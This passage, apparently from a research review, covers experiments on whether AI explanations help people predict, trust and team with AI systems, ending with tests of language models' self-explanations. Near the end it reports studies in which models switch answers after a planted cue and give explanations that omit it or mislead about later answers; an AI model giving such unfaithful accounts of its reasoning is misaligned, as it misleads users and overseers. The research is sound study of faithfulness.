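Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 20 points for LIME on income records and about 1 to 18 for Prototype on counterfactual tests. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one would look significant on average even if no explanation had any effect, so two is modest evidence. The intervals are wide enough that some of the other explanations could have helped by five points or more without the effect being detected. Since everyone got explanations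 in the second round, part of any gain could also have come from studying the examples twice.

The failed predictions show what information people lacked. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" became "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". Only seven of 13 responses given after explanations predicted the switch. Anchor's rule that "bittersweet" led to a positive output gave people no information about a sentence without that word. LIME gave a baseline of 0.91 and weights smaller than 0.04 for five words, including the three that changed. Removing all three would shift LIME's total by less than 0.12, so a participant who trusted the numbers would confidently predict the wrong answer.

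### Using language models as the test subjects

In some recent simulation tests, a language model takes the place of the human participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If a language model can work out the output from the input alone, it will score well even with a useless explanation. If it predicts, for example, 85% of outputs correctly with explanations and 84% without them, the explanations account for only one percentage point. The remedy, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, is to measure accuracy without explanations first.

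Even a well-controlled score of this kind would measure what a language model can extract from an explanation. A person may extract less because of limited time and memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from 16 examples by the time they had to make predictions.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also describes 2025 work by Limpijankit and colleagues, who extended counterfactual tests to systems that generate text. They found that explanations helped more on tasks that depend on skill than on those that depend on knowledge.

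### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the same illusion.

The participants saw 16 loan requests and a system's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. The system was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. A table made with the SHAP method showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate from a baseline of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimated risk by 7 percentage points. This effect can differ for a borrower with another income or credit history, although it would be natural to conclude from the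 table that dependents always lower the risk by about that much.

The researchers asked 107 online workers to rate their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points.

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system works | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

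The explanations made people more confident, and they remained so after taking the test. Their confidence ratings fell only after they saw their results, and ended up lower than before the explanations. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly. Six questions offered five ranges for the risk, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk, so random guessing would produce an average of 6/5 + 2/3, or about 1.9, correct answers.

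In a second group, 40 people did the tasks with a researcher present. They spent longer on the tasks and got an average of 2.85 questions right. Writing an explanation lowered their average rating from 4.60 to 3.95, while the smaller fall among the online workers was not significant. Explaining may therefore correct some overconfidence, but people may need to see that their predictions were wrong before they give up the rest.

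The participants had learned something, since both groups did better than guessing and their wrong answers were closer to the right range than random ones would have been. But everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study cannot show how much they learned from SHAP. It is better evidence that people's ratings were too high than that the explanations were useless.

In the music recommender experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people without the extra lesson also grew more confident but did no better on the test. More technical expertise may not prevent this. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists and machine learning engineers accepted visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find problems.

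### First impressions

People also tend to give too much weight to the first information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that anchoring affects people's mental models of explainable AI systems and how much people rely on those systems.

Suppose two people each see a system handle 24 cases and get six wrong, but one sees the errors at the start and the other at the end. The first may expect more errors in future than the second, even though both have seen the same evidence. Researchers could therefore mistake an effect of order for an effect of the explanations if their experiment happened to show one explanation with early errors and another with late ones.

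Researchers can control when participants see the AI make errors. Buçinca and colleagues placed the AI's errors at the same six positions for everyone in their online experiments. In a study of medical-style diagnosis, Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, made sure the AI was right about the first six cases each participant saw. Such controls make groups comparable, but they give everyone the same first impression, so they do not show what people would have believed if the AI had done badly at first.

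### Why ratings cannot replace a test

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing them, so Hase and Bansal checked whether ratings were a good substitute. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. The composite was among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions. The study also found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a small link in either direction remains possible.

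A designer who chooses explanations by how understandable people find them could discard the more useful kind. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, yet these improved the overall accuracy of their decisions, while explanations that listed the influence of each feature did not. The study measured people's decisions, not their predictions of the system.

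Trust is no more reliable as a measure. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased system when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful explanations revealed it.

### From prediction to decisions

Success on a prediction test may not carry over to decisions either. Buçinca and colleagues ran their fat-content task online in two forms. In one, 183 people knew the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 65 people judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice and explanations. The AI was right 75% of the time in both.

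| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Share preferring this explanation, prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share preferring this explanation, decision task | 37% | 63% |

People caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates than with the ingredient lists, but the results of the prediction test did not suggest that they would. People making decisions still preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

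The prediction test and the decision task agreed on average results. Weighting the cases by how often the AI was right gives overall accuracy of about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredients, and the measured difference was not significant. But the prediction test did not show which explanations would better help someone whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's output, but when they make their own decisions they can skip it and accept the advice. If so, making people try harder should help, though this is uncertain. Johnson told some participants that they could lose a larger bonus and that the disease was life-threatening. Those participants took longer over their diagnoses than people with less at stake but accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. They had no explanations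 to study, so they may have had nothing useful to do with the extra effort.

Predicting a system's output and catching its errors also require different knowledge. If a loan system always refuses applicants under 25, a user who knows this can predict every such refusal without knowing which ones are mistakes. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the clear formula's output were worse at correcting its largest error.

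### Which interventions have worked

The evidence that people can learn to predict a system is strongest when the system is simple or its designers know how it works. In some of the tests below, participants had to predict the system's next output, while in the music test they had to say which action would produce a particular result.

| What people received | System | People tested | Effect on prediction |
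|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature formula in full (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Price formula | Online workers | Better |
| Eight-feature formula in full (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Price formula | Online workers | Worse |
| 15-minute lesson (Kulesza and colleagues) | Music recommender | People with almost no computer science | Better, and still so on day five |
| Complete decision trees (Paleja and colleagues) | Minecraft agent | 48 people watching recorded play | Better |
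| LIME (Hase and Bansal) | Neural network, income records | Students with some technical training | Better |
| Prototype (Hase and Bansal) | Neural networks, both tasks | Students with some technical training | Better on altered inputs only |
| Saliency maps and reward bars (Anderson and colleagues) | Neural network agent in a strategy game | People with no AI training | No reliable gain |

The two gains with neural networks are the least certain, and both networks were small. The one that classified incomes had two hidden layers of 50 units each and used columns of data that people could read, such as those in a personnel file. AlphaZero's users have no comparable columns to read, and the study in which grandmasters were taught its concepts had no control group.

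A designer who wants users to predict a large network's outputs therefore has little basis for choosing an explanation without testing it on them. The test should include examples without explanations, for comparison, and cases where the system is wrong. Showing users their results could also make the test part of their training, since in Chromik and colleagues' study participants' confidence finally fell when they saw how they had done.

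## Do explanations improve the team's results?

In many experiments, people given a system's advice and explanations made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies of this kind and noticed that the system would have done even better alone. Three of their examples show this pattern.

| Task | People alone | System alone | People with advice and explanations |
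|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Judging whether a person has a high income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

These are cases of augmentation without complementary performance, and it is unclear how the explanations helped. When a system is right 87% of the time and people do little better than chance, anything that makes people agree with the system more often will raise their score, whether or not they understand the system.

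### Evenly matched partners

Bansal and colleagues studied the effect of explanations when copying the system is no longer the best strategy. They chose three tasks that online workers could do without training: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They picked items on which the system was about as accurate as the average person. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. In a pilot study, unaided people had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law school questions.

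The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that LIME had identified as influential. One version highlighted only the evidence for the system's answer, and another also highlighted the evidence against it. An "adaptive" version added the opposing evidence only when the system's confidence was low. To see whether better explanations would help, the researchers also selected some highlights by hand. They wrote all the explanations for the law school questions themselves, because they found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right.

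Teams outperformed both people alone and the system alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the system scored 84%, and people who saw its answers and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw the evidence for its answers scored 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). On no task did adding an explanation, even one prepared by a person, significantly improve results over showing only the system's answers and confidence.

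The explanations may have added little because participants could already see the system's confidence scores. The system was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident, but on only 18 of the other 25. A person who accepted its answers on the 25 most confident reviews and judged the rest herself with 82% accuracy would get 24 + 0.82 × 25 = 44.5 out of 50 right, or 89%, which matches the participants' average. This is a rough estimate, because the reviews where the system was less confident were probably harder for people too. But some participants described using a rule like this, such as trusting the system whenever its confidence was above 85%.

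The overall averages also combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school questions, people who saw only the evidence for the system's answer did better when the system was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes there were obvious enough that people learned to rely on it less.

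### When more agreement helps

Whether a persuasive explanation improves results depends on how often the system is right. In a yes-or-no task, a person who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer, so the team's accuracy is

aH + (1 − a)(1 − F).

Here, a is the system's accuracy, H is the share of right advice the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice she accepts. Suppose explanations raise H from 85% to 90% and F from 50% to 65%.

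| | System right 80% of the time | System right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 + 10 = 78% | 59.5 + 15 = 74.5% |
| With explanations | 72 + 7 = 79% | 63 + 10.5 = 73.5% |

The same change in behaviour helps with one system and hurts with the other. The gains and losses cancel out when the system is right 75% of the time (5a = 15(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy).

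With the more accurate system, the explanation raises the team's score by a point, even though it increases overreliance and makes the person worse at telling right advice from wrong (d′ falls from 1.04 to 0.90). The team would score 80% if she accepted all the advice. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in the earlier studies, so gains like those are weak evidence that explanations improved anyone's judgement.

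### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each result with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For example, if individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, g = 0.5 is a difference of five points.

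People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). In the ten-point example, the team would be 6.4 points ahead of people alone and 2.3 points behind the better partner.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give these topics less attention and study how people and AI divide the work. This result does not show that explanations have no effect, because the analysis compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, systems and participants, and results varied greatly. Explanations might help in some settings and do harm in others, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect effects that depend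 on a combination of factors.

The relative strength of the partners mattered much more. Teams did better than either partner alone when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when it was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people alone were more accurate than the AI at identifying birds but less accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. Teams outscored the AI on the birds but not on the reviews.

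Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported an update that covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The analysis includes 1,955 effects from 420 papers so far and will update automatically as new papers appear. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In experiments that also tested the AI alone (171 effects), teams again did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35).

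This time, explanations were associated with more augmentation (p = 0.002), but the researchers report no such link for synergy. They call the analysis exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and because those features overlap. Even if explanations did cause the gain, people's judgement may not have improved. Augmentation was also larger when the AI was stronger than people, and in that case an explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores.

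The automated method also calls for caution. A second AI agent checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after a full reading, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. The researchers' own checks were equally small, and they call for larger independent audits. Smaller experiments also tended to report more augmentation, which can be a sign that some disappointing results went unpublished.

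### Advice that people can check

In a few experiments, explanations have helped people working with a system do better than either did alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these explanations all let people check whether the system's answer is right.

Their main example is a maze. The system predicts whether there is a way through and highlights a path. A person can follow that path in moments, even if finding one would take a long search. Suppose that the system is right on 80 of 100 mazes, that a person working alone would be right on 90, and that she can always tell from the highlighted path whether the system is right. She accepts the 80 correct answers and solves the other 20 mazes herself. If she is as accurate on those as usual, the team gets 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 98 right, even though the system is less accurate than she is. In practice, the path can often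 confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out. If it runs into a wall, another route may still work.

Highlighting the words that led a system to call a review positive shows the reader what influenced the system, but not whether the system was right. Most decision aids that researchers have studied, such as those for predicting reoffending or detecting fake reviews, give explanations of this kind. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the system's workings largely irrelevant to whether it improves individual decisions, although a faithful explanation may help a developer find faults.

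Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations allowed people to check the answer, and teams achieved complementary performance in all five. Teams achieved it in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also achieved it when shown only the system's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the results were already public.

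AlphaZero produces both kinds of explanation. A strong player can check a line that forces checkmate, but to check a value of 0.25 she has to analyse the position herself.

### How much could an explanation add?

A program usually calculates an explanation from the system's input and output, so the explanation contains no information that is not already in them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an ideal decision-maker, who makes perfect use of all the information in the input, would gain nothing from such an explanation. Real people miss things, so explanations might help them. The researchers propose estimating the possible benefit before testing an explanation on users.

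Suppose an ideal analyst who sees only a person's unaided verdicts on some reviews could be right 82% of the time. The analyst would reach 83% if also shown the explanations, and 95% if shown everything in the reviews. The information in the explanations that the person was not already using adds one percentage point of accuracy. The explanations could still lead to a larger gain, but only if they help the person use more of the information in the reviews.

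Guo and colleagues reanalysed the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgements. They argue that a pilot study of people working unaided would have predicted the disappointing result.

They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. Compared with showing the system's prediction alone, highlighting influential words raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights cannot help anyone recognise a fake, so they probably made people more willing to follow a system that was right 87% of the time. Without the random highlights for comparison, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from highlighting influential words.

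Guo and colleagues argue, against Fok and Weld, that an explanation can help without revealing the right answer. For example, it can show that the system is unreliable on a case and prompt the user to draw on knowledge the system lacks. Some experiments support this. In Mercado and colleagues' study, commanders rejected more bad plans when they could compare the agent's reasoning with outside information, and the StarCraft players used explanations to learn when their agent would fail. But neither result shows that the team did better than either partner working alone, which is the outcome Fok and Weld are trying to explain. Checkable answers seem to be the most direct way to achieve that outcome, but there is no good reason to think they are the only way.

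### The cost of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it is not worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) applies a cost-benefit theory from behavioural economics. A user can accept the advice, do the task herself or check the system's answer, and she compares the effort each option takes with what she could gain.

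Suppose a system is wrong on 20% of cases and each wrong decision costs the user £5. If checking always reveals an error and lets her correct it, each check saves her 0.2 × £5 = £1 on average. If a check takes effort that she values at £1.50, she will accept the advice without checking. An explanation that cuts this effort to 50p makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes as long to study as the task itself changes nothing. This could explain why so many explanations have failed to reduce overreliance. If the system improved until it was wrong on only 5% of cases, a check would save just 25p on average, and she would stop checking again.

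The theory predicts that people will check more when mistakes have worse consequences. Johnson's diagnosis experiment only partly fits this prediction, since people with more at stake took longer but accepted more wrong advice.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that people may pay little attention to explanations. They analyzed data from 283 people who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's answer, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

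To catch people who weren't taking the task seriously, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of those who received this test and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. Yet they were not careless overall. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's answers, and those who decided quickly did no worse than those who took longer. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in the case with the hidden instruction, so they had little reason to keep reading. Across all cases, people made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them.

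When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. Written explanations made people more willing to switch, but not always better at judging when the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read written explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The researchers had designed the study to answer other questions, so these comparisons need confirmation.

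### Making people think first

If people skip explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions. In one, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing explanations did.

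They also had drawbacks. People liked them less, and the benefits went disproportionately to those who enjoy demanding thinking.

Reducing overreliance may not improve results either, because people may also become less willing to accept right advice. In the earlier worked example, suppose forced reflection reverses the effect of the explanation, so that acceptance of wrong advice falls from 65% to 50% and acceptance of right advice falls from 90% to 85%. The team then gains one percentage point with the system that is right 70% of the time but loses one with the system that is right 80% of the time.

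Spillner and colleagues' results suggest this is a real risk. Their participants also had to commit to an answer first, and they rejected the AI's advice in about half the cases where it would have corrected them. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. They may have become attached to an answer they had thought about carefully, or they may have had better reasons for it. Designers therefore need to know which mistake is more common and more harmful before they slow users down.

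### Learning from feedback

A user who finds out whether each decision was right can gradually learn which explanations to trust, but most experiments don't give people this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback.

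The table compares teams with the better partner working alone, so a positive number means that the team beat both.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | g = 0.12 (98 effects) | g = −0.17 (272 effects) |
| Conditions with explanations | g = 0.30 (24 effects) | g = −0.31 (148 effects) |

Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner, human or AI, working alone, while teams given both may have done better than that partner. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. If they are right, the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect of explanations partly because so few experiments gave people a chance to learn how to use them.

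The evidence for this is limited. The positive result for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effects, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No study compared people who got feedback with people who did not, and the studies that provided feedback may differ from the others in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other study features one at a time, but only an experiment that varies the feedback can settle the question.

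Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows why such a comparison matters. Their participants received feedback after every item, and those given explanations outperformed both people alone and the system alone. But participants given confidence scores without explanations did just as well, so the result doesn't show that the explanations helped.

Feedback is also harder to provide outside the laboratory. A judge may wait years to find out whether someone reoffends, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. In such jobs, users could practise on old cases with known outcomes.

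### Better results without better understanding

All the approaches so far depend on a person judging the system's advice well. A rival view is that designers should reduce this dependence, for example by giving people and AI separate parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned the parts in advance. Their average gain over the better partner was small and far from significant (g = 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 update, dividing the work correlated with better results on both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031), but this analysis was again exploratory.

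Another way is to combine judgements that people and AI make independently. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice.

Consider again the person who is right 70% of the time and the system that is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, both are right on 56 and they disagree on 38. A second person with 70% accuracy decides those 38, so the total is

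56 + 0.7 × 38 = 82.6.

This is better than the system's 80, and nobody has had to learn where the system fails. It is slightly below the 84.6 that the single person in the original example could reach by using her knowledge of the error boundary.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten sets of human decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and reoffending. They calculated how accurate every possible pair of unaided people would have been with the AI and compared this with the accuracy of people who had received its advice. The confirmation tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Against advice with explanations, it was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, which made them poor tiebreakers.

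The advantage came mostly from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When correct advice conflicted with people's own answers, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the independent tiebreaker agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. But the procedure did worse when the AI was wrong. When wrong advice conflicted with people's own answers, they kept their answers 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Where the AI's errors cause much more harm than a person's, a higher average score might not justify accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

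The comparison also favours the confirmation tree because it can bring in a second person, which it did in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that hospitals could save their most experienced doctors for these cases. A fairer test would also give the person with AI advice a colleague to consult when she disagrees with it.

Combining independent judgements is most practical when a task consists of separate decisions with a few possible answers. Even then, if the first person and the AI make the same mistake, as they would on 6 of the 100 questions in the example, nobody looks at the case again. Someone who supervises a drone or takes over a chess position from AlphaZero cannot reduce the work to a series of votes, because she still has to anticipate what the system will do next.

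## What language models and agents change

Vaccaro and colleagues found in October 2026 that people working with generative AI still tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone, so users of newer systems still need to know when to rely on them. But users now have different information to judge by. A chess program returns a move and a loan system returns a score, while a language model returns text and can answer questions on almost any subject and give reasons when asked.

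A language model's network consists of learned numbers, like AlphaZero's. Developers first train it to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. They then adjust the same numbers so that its answers are closer to what people prefer. Lin (2026) describes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* how the finished network gives a probability to every possible next token and a separate procedure picks one, often with some randomness. Because the same question can get different answers, even a user with an excellent mental model cannot predict all of them.

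### Judging a model's abilities from a few answers

Nobody can test a language model on everything they might ask it, so users try a few questions and guess from the answers what else it can do. These guesses may be less reliable than similar guesses about a new colleague. A user can safely assume that a colleague who solves university physics problems can also do school arithmetic, but a language model that solves the same problems may still fail at arithmetic.

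Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that a better model can be less useful if users misjudge what it can do. Suppose a user has 100 questions on arithmetic, 50 on single-variable calculus and 50 on multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. She realises this and asks it only the arithmetic questions, so she gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. She sees it solve a hard problem, assumes it can do all the mathematics, and asks it everything, so she gets 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Model B is at least as good as model A on every question, but she is better off with A if a wrong answer does her more harm than a right one does her good.

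To study how people generalise, the researchers asked online participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The 18,972 responses covered 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt a change.

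People revised their estimates in patterns that a small language model could learn. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one pair that did not, the model correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. It predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%).

Some of these revisions were mistaken. In one puzzle, football players swap positions several times, and Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where one of them ended up. Participants who saw this became more confident that the model would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

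Vafa and colleagues then tested eight language models, using the small model's predictions of what people would believe. Each question contributed

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

to a model's score. Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's predicted confidence that it will be right, and α is how heavily wrong answers count. The researchers scaled the total so that 1 is the best possible score. With α = 1, which suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. The much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly.

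The difference at α = 99 is very small, however. At that value, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b on those questions. People would therefore have given wrong answers from both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. This is stronger evidence that people cannot tell where any of these models fail than that they judge the larger ones worse. The estimates also assume that a person has seen only one earlier answer. All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expect that people may generalise differently as they learn more about language models.

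### How wording and length affect confidence

Users also judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

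The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users do not normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter of its chosen answer.

A user's confidence in a model's answers can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a user rates every answer as 80% likely to be right. Her calibration is off by 20 percentage points, and her discrimination is no better than chance because she gives right and wrong answers the same rating. If longer explanations led her to say 90% every time, her calibration error would grow to 30 points and her discrimination would not improve.

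The study measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people scored only about 0.6. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They might overestimate it less in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

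In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure", as they should be. But they were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The longer text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

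Developers could make a model's wording match its internal confidence. Researchers estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match, and both calibration and discrimination improved. This was a simulation, and no users tried such a system.

Even then, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who know an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one, so users who can look up the answer might benefit more than these participants did.

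### How researchers test a model's explanations

When a language model explains its answer, the explanation is more text from the same network. Because it learned from human writing, the network can produce a reason that would make sense for a person but had little effect on its answer. The model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought, or write a post-hoc explanation afterwards.

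Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's explanation by planting a cue in the question. For example, they might add to a multiple-choice question a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its explanation never mentions the professor, the explanation has left out something that changed the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that such cues sway newer models less often, so the tests find fewer failures whether or not explanations have become more faithful. They quote a 2025 statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it had no viable dedicated way to evaluate the faithfulness of a model's reasoning.

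*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapts the counterfactual simulation test to explanations in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was factually correct and coherent, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer other questions.

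Chen and colleagues measured the precision of models' explanations, which is how often a model answers follow-up questions as its explanation implies. They counted only questions for which the explanation implied an answer. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions and was not substantially higher for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations. It was also unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make them more faithful.

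These figures do not show how much the explanations helped, because the researchers did not test predictions without them.

### Recent results on self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues addressed this by having predictors work with and without the explanation. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

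If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted each model's answers to follow-up questions. These questions came from real data sets and differed from the original case in one or two features, such as age. Every model's explanations raised prediction accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

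The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain with each kind of explanation, averaged over the top three models in each family.

| Model family | With its own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
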